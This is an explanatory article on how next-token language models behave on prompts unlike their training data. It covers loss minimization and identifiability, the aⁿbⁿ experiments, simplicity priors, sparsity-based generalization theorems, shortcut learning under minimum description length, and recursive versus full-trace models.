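# How next-token predictors generalize to prompts unlike their training data

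## What does a next-token predictor learn, and when is a prompt new to it?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build one by adjusting a neural network, over a very large body of text, until it assigns high probabilities to the pieces that actually come next. The finished model accepts any text as its input, or prompt, and returns probabilities even for text that no person would ever have written. The training text contains nothing to copy those probabilities from. Researchers have studied where they come from with proofs about artificial languages, and with experiments on chess games, ciphers and models trained only on old text.

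### From text to probabilities

The pieces are called tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a token as a word or part of a word. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the network processes it. Common English words mostly stay whole, while the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

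A model with a fixed list of whole words would keep running into words outside it. Jurafsky and Martin report that the number of distinct words in a text grows a little faster than the square root of its length. If the list instead contains word fragments, including single letters or bytes, the tokenizer can spell out any word from it, so a prompt never contains a token missing from the model's list (its vocabulary). A new prompt is nearly always new in how its tokens are arranged.

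The network replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that represents the token. Many layers of arithmetic turn these lists into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary and the prompt "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process. Since e raised to any power is positive, every token gets some probability after every prompt, however strange.

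A model whose training stops at predicting text is a base model. Most people only use post-trained models, which developers have trained further. Developers usually train the base model first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one, then on problems with checkable answers. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives the base and post-trained versions of Ministral-3-8B the same prompt, "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The base model continues the text, because nothing in its training marks those words as one side of a conversation.

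The mathematics below describes base models. Post-training trains the model for goals other than predicting web text, so when a post-trained model responds strangely to an unusual prompt, the cause could be either pretraining or post-training.

### The loss and its minimum

Training a base model lowers its average cross-entropy loss over billions of positions in the training text. At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

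The training corpus is a sample from some source, and a full description of that source would be a list of all possible documents with a probability for each. This is the training distribution. It fixes, for any text that can occur, how likely each next token is given the text so far. These probabilities are the conditionals of the training distribution, and a model with the lowest possible average loss reproduces them. To see why, take one context and write p(x) for the true probability that token x follows it and q(x) for the model's. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

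−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that remains even when the probabilities are known exactly. It doesn't depend on q. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative. This follows because log z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, so the negative of the KL divergence, Σ p(x) log [q(x)/p(x)], is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is zero or less. The KL divergence is zero only if q and p agree on every token, so the lowest possible loss is the entropy, and only the true conditional distribution reaches it.

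If two continuations are equally likely, a model that assigns each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that assigns them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20, and the difference of 0.51 is its KL divergence from the true distribution.

The same split holds for whole documents, as *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) shows. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) writes the loss over a corpus as an average over the distinct contexts in it, weighted by how often each occurs, so contexts that never occur have no weight.

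Developers can compute the loss only on the text they have, which is a sample from the source. A network that minimized this loss completely would memorize the corpus, reproducing its frequencies even where they are accidents of the sample. Developers therefore also measure the loss on text from the same source that they kept out of training. A low loss on this held-out text is evidence that the model's predictions are close to the source's conditional probabilities, for the kinds of context that the source produces.

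### A corpus of three sentences

Jurafsky and Martin use a miniature corpus that is small enough to do all this by hand:

> I am Sam
>
> Sam I am
>
> I do not like green eggs and ham

Treat each sentence as a complete document. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the general definition: the probability of a prefix is the total probability of all the texts that begin with it, and a conditional is one prefix probability divided by another. With counts in place of probabilities, two sentences begin with "I" and one of those goes on with "am", so the conditional probability of "am" after an opening "I" is 1/2. (The textbook's own calculation looks only at the previous word, wherever it stands. "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, which gives 2/3.)

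For the prompt "Sam I do", the probability that "not" comes next is the number of training sentences that begin "Sam I do not" divided by the number that begin "Sam I do". Both counts are zero, and 0/0 has no value. A probability of zero would mean that "not" never follows this prompt, but 0/0 doesn't tell us whether it does. More copies of the same three sentences would not help, because none of them begins "Sam I do".

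Before neural networks replaced them, language models worked by counting, and their designers had to write a rule for prompts that never occurred in the corpus. One old rule adds 1 to every count. The corpus here has ten different words plus an end-of-sentence marker, so after "Sam I do" each of the eleven possibilities gets a probability of 1/11. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), which counts over trillions of tokens, uses a different rule that drops words from the beginning of the prompt until the rest has occurred somewhere. Applied to the same three sentences, this rule drops "Sam", finds "I do" once, followed by "not", and gives "not" a probability of 1.

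Nobody writes such a rule for a neural network. The softmax still outputs eleven positive numbers after "Sam I do", just as it does after "Sam I". Those numbers depend on which hypothesis the network has learned, where a hypothesis is a complete rule for what follows any prompt, seen or unseen. Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture, the initialization and the training procedure favours one hypothesis that fits the training data over another. The best-known proposed inductive bias is simplicity bias, a tendency to favour hypotheses with short descriptions.

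### Three senses of "new"

People can mean different things when they call a prompt new to a model, and only some of those meanings lead to 0/0 in an interesting way.

A prompt is new in the weakest sense if it does not appear in the corpus. Nearly every prompt longer than a few tokens is new in this sense. OpenAI's GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. The 5 trillion tokens that Liu and colleagues indexed can contain at most 5 trillion of these prompts, or about one in 2 × 10^34.

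Most of those 10^47 strings are gibberish, so ordinary prose is a fairer test. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that 6% of the two-word sequences and 31% of the three-word sequences in held-out text were missing from the training corpus, Wikitext-103. A far larger corpus lengthens the typical match by only a few words. For each token in a set of held-out documents, Liu and colleagues measured how much of the text just before it occurred anywhere in a training corpus of 360 billion tokens. The median was six tokens. They had first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the held-out ones, so the figure would be higher for text full of quotations and boilerplate, though still far shorter than a paragraph.

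Models routinely handle prompts that are new in this sense, so absence from the corpus is a poor explanation when a model does something strange. It is also a poor measure of originality, because long sequences rarely recur by chance in anyone's text. For this reason, *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) compares the output of models with fresh human writing.

A prompt can also be impossible under the source, which is a stronger condition than being absent from the training data. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a corpus contains "ruby" and "slippers" but happens to lack "ruby slippers". That phrase is possible, since it is good English and a larger sample from the same source would eventually include it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, study a source that produces only strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as "aabb".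 No document from this source can begin with "abaa", their example of an impossible prompt. The conditional is again 0/0, but now in the source itself, so collecting more data cannot fix this.

A prompt is novel in the strict sense if it has zero or vanishing probability under the training distribution. Probabilities of exactly zero are rare outside artificial languages. The web is full of typing errors, jokes and corrupted files, so we can't safely rule out any short string there. Reizinger and colleagues consider a tiny but positive probability more realistic. The next-token distribution given such a prompt is then mathematically defined, but a corpus of any practical size contains almost no evidence about it.

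*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the source of a web-text model's training data to a camera pointed at the world. The camera is the whole process by which events lead people to put text on the internet and developers scrape, filter and tokenize it. On a strict reading, a newspaper from the year after the scrape has probability zero under this source, although it may look much like earlier newspapers.

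That example points to another sense of "new", in which the prompt differs from the training text in some feature that matters to the answer. A model's corpus may not have included the exact question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, but it probably contained many other questions about authors, each followed by an answer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn from those that answers follow questions, so the new wording hardly matters. Even a prompt with almost no chance of appearing in the training text may differ from it only in ways that don't affect the answer. A lease dated 30 February will not appear in a carefully edited collection of contracts, but the date doesn't affect which party pays for the heating.

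Whether a feature of a prompt matters depends partly on the model. Suppose a model whose training text contained only short sums is asked to add two forty-digit numbers. If the network has learned to add digit by digit and carry, the length does not matter, but if it has only stored the answers to short sums, those answers will not cover this one. So we cannot tell from the text alone whether a prompt is new in this sense. We also need to know which hypothesis the network has learned, which is usually what we are trying to find out.

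The common term "out-of-distribution" refers to inputs drawn from a different source than the training data, but it does not separate these cases. The *Wall Street Journal* is out-of-distribution for a model that counts short word sequences in Shakespeare, and the textbook shows that such a model is nearly useless for predicting it. Both sources are in English, but the model relies on exact word sequences, and few of them appear in both.

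Researchers have tested models on several kinds of novel prompts. Some prompts break a rule that every training document in an artificial language or game obeyed. Others split familiar words into tokens in a way the tokenizer never would, or include tokens that are in the vocabulary but hardly occurred in training. Researchers have also tried text in ciphers and other encodings, tasks in little-used programming languages, familiar puzzles with altered rules, and questions about times after the training data ends. When researchers built the source of the training data themselves, they can prove that it gives a prompt probability zero. With web text, they usually have to estimate a prompt's rarity from whatever part of the corpus they can search, and many developers do not publish their training data.

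## Does minimizing the loss settle what the model does on a new prompt?

A prompt that the training distribution can never produce does not affect the loss, so two models can both reach the lowest possible loss and still give opposite answers to that prompt. Reizinger and colleagues make this point central to their position paper, *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024), and conclude that good prediction of held-out text cannot by itself explain some of the abilities people value in language models.

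### Models that agree on every possible document

Over whole documents, the KL divergence between a source p and a model q is a sum over prefixes:

KL(p‖q) = Σ P(s) × KL(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))

Here P(s) is the probability of the prefix s, and the other factor is the divergence for the next token. If P(s) is zero, the prefix adds nothing to the sum. For any model, however accurate, replacing its predictions after that prefix with any others would not change the loss.

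In Reizinger and colleagues' source, aⁿbⁿ, every document has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, and at least three hypotheses that fit the source perfectly continue it differently. One is to add b's until the counts match, which gives "abaabb". Another is to count only the a's before the first b and stop after that many b's, which adds nothing to "abaa" because the document should have ended after "ab". A third is to write a's forever after any misplaced a. After "aab", which can begin a document from the source, all three call for one more b.

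Of the 256 strings of eight a's and b's, only five can begin a document: eight a's, or four to seven a's followed by b's. The loss constrains the model's predictions after those five strings but not after the other 251. Of the 1,048,576 strings of twenty letters, only 11 can begin a document.

Statisticians call something identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) explains that a language model is identifiable if the test loss (the loss on held-out text) has only one minimum. In the "abaa" example, models with identical losses are different functions from prompts to probabilities, which Reizinger and colleagues call functional non-identifiability.

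They also tested how much such models can differ in practice. They trained a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, on aⁿbⁿ. They gave it eight-letter prompts that broke the ordering rule and checked whether its completions still had equal numbers of a's and b's. For comparison, they trained an adversarial version to break the equal-count rule on such prompts and an oracle version to follow it.

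| Training | Validation loss | Prompts on which the model kept the equal-count rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary likelihood | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% |

The results come from 20 runs with different random seeds. The losses are close but not identical, and they happen to rank the models in the same order as the scores do. The rule-breaking prompts have no weight in the validation loss, so its ranking must come from small differences in how well each model predicts ordinary strings of a's and b's. You couldn't tell from losses of 0.0215 and 0.0223 that one model keeps the rule almost half the time and the other never does.

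### The saturation regime

Deep learning theorists have mostly asked why, when a large network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, the fit that training finds also does well on held-out data. In this setting, called the interpolation regime, the test loss still separates good fits from bad ones. In the saturation regime, however, more than one model minimizes both the training loss and the test loss, so more held-out text from the same source would not help anyone choose between them.

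*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term for models whose outputs equal the true conditional probabilities. The researchers worked with masked language models, which fill in blanks in a sentence instead of predicting the next token. They generated training text from simple sources whose exact probabilities they could calculate, so they could tell when a model had reached the minimum loss.

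One of these sources was a randomly generated grammar with an entropy of 3.196, the lowest loss any model could reach. An ordinary Transformer with 235 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) reached a loss of 3.204. The researchers trained another with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks, and it reached 3.206. They then used each model's internal representations to classify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. The ordinary model scored 89.9% on one task and 49.2% on another, while the model with the extra objective scored 83.1% and 42.3%.

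They also considered a "lookup table" model that uses the exact probabilities as its representation of a sentence. It has the lowest possible loss, but it scored worst of the three, at 71.2% and 39.7%. The ordinary Transformer had therefore learned something useful about the grammar that a simple classifier could not extract from its predictions alone.

Reizinger and colleagues use the term parameter non-identifiability for cases where different parameters produce the same probabilities but can give different results after further training. Unlike the two models in the aⁿbⁿ example, which a suitable prompt would distinguish, these models might agree on every prompt and differ only after more training. Two base models with matching predictions could therefore behave differently after the same post-training.

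How similar two such models must be internally depends on how exactly their predictions agree. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study a model's representation of a prompt, which is the list of numbers it computes just before scoring the tokens. If two models give identical probabilities on every input, and their representations use all the available dimensions, one model's representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, so a researcher could translate between them with a single matrix.

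Two models can give nearly the same next-token probabilities even when no linear transformation turns one model's representations of the prompts into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models with the same top token after every prompt but different arrangements of the token vectors. As they lengthen these vectors, both models become more confident in the top token and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero, while the representations of the prompts stay fixed.

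### When the prompt is rare instead of impossible

If P(s) is positive for every prefix s, every prefix contributes to the loss, so the exact minimum determines what the model predicts after every prompt. Web text seems to come close to meeting this condition, because it gives almost any string some probability.

But no trained network reaches that exact minimum, and a rare prompt adds almost nothing to the gap between the network's loss and the minimum. Reizinger and colleagues therefore define a weaker property. For a given ε > 0, a behaviour is ε-non-identifiable if two models can have a KL divergence of at most ε and still differ in that behaviour.

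Suppose one document in a billion begins with a certain prompt, after which "yes" has probability 0.999 and "no" has 0.001. A model matches the source everywhere else but swaps these two numbers. Its divergence from the source after this prompt is

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.001) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.999) = 0.998 × ln 999 ≈ 6.9 nats

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. Multiplied by the prompt's probability of 10⁻⁹, this comes to about 7 × 10⁻⁹ nats per document. A held-out set of ten million documents has only about a 1% chance of containing the prompt even once. If the prompt did turn up, the model would nearly always get it wrong, with a loss of about 6.9 at that token. The average hides this because the occasion is so rare.

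A model whose average loss is only 0.001 nats per token above the minimum could still make a reversal this complete once in every 6,900 tokens. These errors could all fall on one unusual kind of prompt, and the average loss would not show it.

Reizinger and colleagues apply the definition to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The prompt might contain several English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word. They take a model that learns from prompts like this and construct another that answers differently after them but agrees with it everywhere else. The KL divergence between the two models is at most a constant times the probability of those prompts, so it is below any given ε if the prompts are rare enough. A near-minimal loss therefore does not imply that a model can learn in context.

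The proposition applies only to prompts that are rare in the training data. Bilingual word lists are common on the web, so a model that handled them badly would have a measurably higher loss. A long prompt of examples for an invented task is a better case, because each added example makes the whole sequence less probable under the training distribution.

A low loss limits how wrong a model can be on common prompts. Each bad prediction adds to the KL divergence in proportion to how often its prompt occurs, so a model with a small divergence can't be badly wrong on a large share of the source's text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a similar argument to show that training on next tokens can also get longer passages right. If a test could distinguish the model's text from the source's, changing the model to pass that test would lower its KL divergence by at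 least a fixed amount. The divergence starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, so after a finite number of changes no such test remains. This result is an average over prompts that the source produces, so it doesn't limit what the model does after "abaa".

### Predictions that share parameters

A neural network uses the same parameters to make its predictions for every prompt, so training on documents that occur also changes its predictions for documents that never occur. The argument so far has left this out by treating each prediction as something a programmer could change separately. A defender of the loss can reply that minimizing it does affect predictions on new prompts, indirectly, through the shared parameters.

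There is good evidence for such links. A network computes its scores for all the tokens from one list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary, which restricts the patterns of scores it can produce. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar restriction on longer continuations. They tabulated a model's token scores after various continuations of each prompt, with one row per prompt. The tables were approximately low-rank, meaning that weighted sums of fairly few patterns came close to reproducing all the rows.

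Golowich and colleagues found largely the same linear relations between prompts in the open model OLMo-1b after they shuffled the tokens of the continuations at random, turning them into nonsense. They also used shuffled text to continue a Wikipedia passage. They first ran the model on the passage followed by shuffled continuations to find suitable weights, then generated the new text by running the model only on shuffled text and combining its scores with those weights. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier checkpoint from the same training run.

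Shared computation can also force a model to make errors on particular inputs. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study copying a string of 0s and 1s. In Transformers with common position encodings, changing one early bit, or even the last bit before the copy begins, can affect the predictions less and less as the string gets longer. They prove that if such a model confidently copies ever longer beginnings of some infinite string, it copies some other string wrongly at every sufficiently large length.

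In one test, a small Transformer trained to copy strings and Google's Gemma 3 4B each had to copy a string of 0s and the same string with its last bit changed to 1. As the strings grew, the probability that the models would copy the final 1 collapsed, while their average losses on the two strings drew closer together. If a model copies 999 bits with certainty and gives the correct last bit a probability of 0.001, its average loss over the 1,000 bits is just 0.0069. A low average loss can therefore hide an error even when the prompt itself is in the test set.

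These findings show that a network's predictions cannot vary freely, but they don't show that the loss determines its predictions on a novel prompt. The loss function is the same for a lookup table, which stores each prediction separately, and for a Transformer. The two differ in how fitting one prompt affects the answer to another, which is part of a model's inductive bias. By appealing to shared parameters, the defender therefore concedes that something other than the loss constrains the answer. Someone who knew only the training distribution and the final loss could not work out what that constraint was.

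Suppose a model can look only at the previous letter. Trained on aⁿbⁿ, it must give the same probabilities after "abaa" as after "aa", because both end in a. The string "abaa" cannot occur in aⁿbⁿ, but the data and the restriction together determine what the model predicts after it. The model's designer chose this restriction, which also prevents the model from counting, so the model cannot reach the lowest loss available to less restricted ones.

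A Transformer's restrictions are looser. The adversarial and oracle versions had the same kind of network and nearly the same loss, yet the adversarial version kept the equal-count rule on 0% of the prompts and the oracle version on 83%. The network's design also doesn't account for all the links between predictions. Golowich and colleagues did not find the low-rank structure in OLMo-1b before training, but it emerged early in training. They leave open how and why that happens.

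### From possible models to trained ones

The argument proves only that other models with the same or nearly the same loss exist. Ordinary training may never produce them, so a trained model's answers to novel prompts need not be arbitrary. Both Reizinger and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had to change the training objective to get their adversarial models. Without that change, the Transformer trained on aⁿbⁿ often kept the equal-count rule on novel prompts, although nothing in the loss rewarded it for doing so. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* follows up this result with a larger set of artificial languages and network designs.

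The test loss still has plenty of uses under this argument. When one model's loss is well below another's on the same held-out text, the first model predicts that text better, and the comparison is informative about similar prompts. Neptune's *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization [Paper Reflection]* (2025), a commentary whose writers also worked on the position paper, calls comparing models by test loss "nearly meaningless", which is too strong as a general claim. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss usually tracks performance on later tasks, and their exceptions are models whose losses almost coincide near the minimum. They could train models that close to the minimum only on simplified data, and in 2022 they considered it too computationally demanding for real text at large scale.

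## Which of the hypotheses that fit the data does training favour?

In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about evidence, now known as the "grue" puzzle after a word he coined later. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) defines grue as green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are grue equally well. The two hypotheses disagree only about 2030 and later, and nobody has observations from then.

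Aaronson and colleagues pose the same puzzle for an image classifier. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The network could have learned x, or it could have learned x XOR y, which equals x when y is 0 and the opposite of x when y is 1. These rules agree on every training photograph and on every held-out photograph from the same source. If the pixel is yellow, however, the XOR rule calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. A network could represent either rule about equally easily, yet nobody seriously expects a classifier to fail this way.

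The usual explanation is Occam's razor. The XOR rule depends on a pixel that no evidence connects with animals, so the simpler rule is more likely to be correct. To use this to predict a language model's behaviour, we need a definition of simplicity and a way to derive next-token probabilities from it.

### Weighting hypotheses by their length

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* offers both for an ideal predictor, adapting a theory by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Each hypothesis is something a computer program could calculate, and its complexity K is the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. (This length is its Kolmogorov complexity.) Before any data arrive, hypothesis i gets the weight 2^(−K(i)), so every extra bit halves the weight. The training data D then multiply the weight by pᵢ(D), the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data. The predicted probability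 of token x after prompt s is the weighted average over all hypotheses:

P(x | s, D) = Σᵢ w(i | D) × pᵢ(x | s)

w(i | D) = 2^(−K(i)) pᵢ(D) / Σⱼ 2^(−K(j)) pⱼ(D)

(The paper's formula divides by the true source's probability of D. Dividing by the sum instead, as Solomonoff's formula does, makes the weights add up to 1.) Nobody can run this predictor, because no program can compute K for every hypothesis. It is a standard for what a rational predictor should do, and a real network may or may not come close to it.

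The paper adapts Solomonoff's theory to allow for impossible prompts. Solomonoff's predictor takes in one long sequence and uses all of it as evidence about the source. After a million documents from aⁿbⁿ, the string "abaa" would rule out aⁿbⁿ as the source. In the adapted version, the training data affect the weights but the prompt does not. The paper illustrates this with a language model whose output someone alters until it is text the model could never have produced. The model then continues from that text, and an observer has to guess the next token. The altered text is not evidence about the model, because the model didn't write it.

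The adapted version also redefines a hypothesis as a list of next-token probabilities after every prompt, including impossible ones, because probabilities for whole documents leave the continuation of "abaa" undefined. Many such lists agree on all the documents but differ after "abaa", and each has its own program and program length.

### Why more data cannot correct the prior

The starting weights are called a prior, and in Solomonoff's original setting they hardly matter in the long run. As long as the true source has some positive weight, the predictions converge to the true probabilities as the sequence grows. The model discussed earlier, which gave two equally likely continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, had an average loss 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits, per token higher than the true source's. Even if that model's program were 1,000 bits shorter than the true source's, about 1,400 of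 these tokens would cancel the advantage, and its weight would then shrink towards zero.

Training data cannot change the relative weights of two hypotheses that differ only on novel prompts. For example, two hypotheses might both fit aⁿbⁿ perfectly, but after "abaa" one adds b's until the counts match and the other writes a's forever. Suppose their shortest programs are 60 and 70 bits long, so the one with the shorter program starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the other. Both give every training document the same probability, so each document multiplies both weights by the same number, and the ratio is still 1,024 to 1 after a billion documents.

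If these were the only hypotheses, the ideal predictor would give "b" a probability of 99.9% after "abaa", or 0.1% if the program lengths were swapped. The answer to a novel prompt therefore comes from the prior, however much data there is.

### When a hypothesis with few features carries over

Aaronson and colleagues use a narrower definition of simplicity to prove a theorem. They assume that the input is divided into n features and call a hypothesis k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. In the grue puzzle, the features are the date and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends only on the kind of stone, so it is 1-sparse. The grue rule also depends on the date.

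Let f be the true rule and h the learned one, both k-sparse, and let A be the set of features that at least one of them uses. A contains at most 2k features. The theorem requires a number of training examples, m, of at least

m ≥ C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant and d measures how flexible the rules are once someone has picked the k features. (It is their VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.) Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse h that gets all the training examples right will also be right on at least a share 1 − ε of the test examples. This holds for every test source in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features can change completely.

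The proof uses the fact that whether f and h disagree on an example depends only on the features in A. If those features have the same distribution in training and testing, the rate of disagreement is the same in both, and an older theorem shows that this rate is small on the training source. Extra features weaken the bound only slightly, because n enters it only through its logarithm.

The red pixel shows why the condition on A includes the features that the learned rule uses. If k is 1, the XOR rule is excluded because it is not 1-sparse. If k is 2, the XOR rule is a candidate that fits all the training data, and the theorem gives no guarantee for photographs with a yellow pixel because that pixel is now in A. The theorem therefore shows that a rule with fewer features can fail in fewer ways when the source changes, but not that a learner will avoid the XOR rule.

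The same reasoning can apply to some impossible prompts. Suppose a predictor trained on aⁿbⁿ uses only the number of a's and the number of b's so far. No training string begins with "abaa", but the predictor has to treat it exactly like "aaab", which does occur, because both contain three a's and one b. It therefore continues with two more b's.

Real inputs rarely come with the right features marked. Whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog depends on thousands of pixels, so the obvious rule for telling them apart is not sparse in pixels. Aaronson and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs. Such sums are closer to what the first layer of a network computes.

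Aaronson and colleagues also tried the idea on American census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. They trained the model on Californians and tested it on Texans. When it used about 102 of the 711 features, it scored 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 702 features, it scored 87.6% and 77.3%. Testing only on Californians would not have revealed the drop of about ten points in Texas. The sparser models also used features whose distributions differed less between the states, although the researchers compared the features one at a time and the theorem requires their joint distribution to match.

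### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a preference for simplicity, which has so far seemed to solve the grue problem, can also cause it. The paper studies an ideal learner that follows the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which means it picks the rule with the shortest description among all those that fit the observed data.

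On fresh data from the same source this works well, because there are few short rules. At most 2²⁰ rules, about a million, can have descriptions of 20 bits or less. A rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a chance of only two in a billion of getting 2,000 random examples right. The chance that any of the million does so is about 0.2%. In general, if the true rule f* has a description of |f*| bits and there are n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error is at most

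(|f*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

This argument holds only if the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Otherwise, a shorter rule is not guaranteed to be right.

Yang and colleagues give an example close to aⁿbⁿ. The task is to accept strings made of some 0s followed by equally many 1s. The training data are all the strings of up to four digits, and only 01 and 0011 are correct. A program that counts and compares works for strings of every length, but a program that lists those two strings may be shorter. If it is, the MDL learner picks the list and rejects 000111. In another example, the learner must decide whether two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. In every negative training example the points lie on separate rings, so checking only whether they are connected fits the data and is easier.

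More varied data would get rid of these shortcuts in this case, because a single six-digit string rules out the list. But someone would have to collect examples from outside the original training domain, and no examples exist for a prompt that the source can never produce.

#### Hiding the irrelevant text

Yang and colleagues tested this with networks that evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. They trained two kinds of model, both six-layer Transformers, on the same calculations. The full-trace model uses the usual chain-of-thought style, writing all its steps into one growing sequence and reading the whole sequence at every step. The recursive model solves each subproblem in a separate context, reading only that context, and passes back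 only the answer.

Both were nearly perfect on held-out calculations no longer than the training ones, which went up to 595 tokens. On longer calculations they came apart:

| Length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive model | Full-trace model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| more than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

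Guessing a digit at random would be right about 10% of the time. The recursive model had an advantage because even a long calculation consists mostly of short subproblems like the ones in training. It lost accuracy only in the longest calculations, where some of the separate contexts were longer than any in training.

Low accuracy alone doesn't show what rule a model has learned, so Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version, a value returned deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. The full-trace and recursive models both scored 100% on held-out examples of that kind. When the value no longer matched the answer, the full-trace model answered 7.0% of examples correctly and gave the planted value on 92.7%. The recursive model, which had no access to that value, answered 87.3% correctly. Across six shortcuts, the full-trace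 model scored at most 14.7% when the shortcut no longer held, while the recursive model scored at least 86.0%.

The full-trace model could have represented the right rule, but training favoured another. Yang and colleagues prove that a full-trace Transformer can imitate the recursive one with a constant number of extra layers and at most a constant factor more parameters. They also prove that whenever the full-trace learner finds a rule shorter than any rule that reads only the subproblem, it gets some subproblem from the training data wrong when it sees that subproblem alone.

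The recursive design in effect fixes which features a hypothesis may use, so it nearly guarantees the condition in Aaronson and colleagues' theorem. But its designers knew in advance that the rest of the trace was irrelevant. For a question about a contract or a novel, nobody can say beforehand which parts of the text are irrelevant to the answer.

### How the preferred feature changes with more data

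Yang and colleagues' learner considers only rules that fit the data perfectly. If imperfect rules are allowed too, the amount of data affects which one is best. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where a message has to contain both the rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. For a rule p and N training examples, the part of the cost that depends on the rule is

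L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the length of the rule's description and D(p) is its KL divergence from the true distribution, in extra bits per example. With little data, description length matters most, which favours a crude rule. Accuracy matters more as the number of examples, N, grows.

Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.20 bits per example, while a better one takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. The better rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.15 bits per example, so it uses fewer bits in total after 6,000 examples.

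Marty and colleagues tested this with a network that had to classify images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was often correlated with the right answer, and a small watermark at the edge of the image gave extra clues. Colour was easy to learn. The watermarks were the most informative, but the network had to memorize a set of patterns to use them.

To estimate the description length of each rule, they trained networks on increasing numbers of images in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on fresh examples before a network reached its final accuracy. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it quickly. They computed the amount of data at which a different rule should start to give the shortest total description, and compared it with the amount at which ordinary networks changed the feature they relied on most.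 The correlation between the two amounts was 0.976 across all variations of the task. However, the networks switched features gradually, whereas under the theory they should switch abruptly.

With more data, networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape in one test, and from using shape to using watermarks in the other. More data can therefore make a model more reliable at first and less reliable later, if the watermarks go with different labels in new images.

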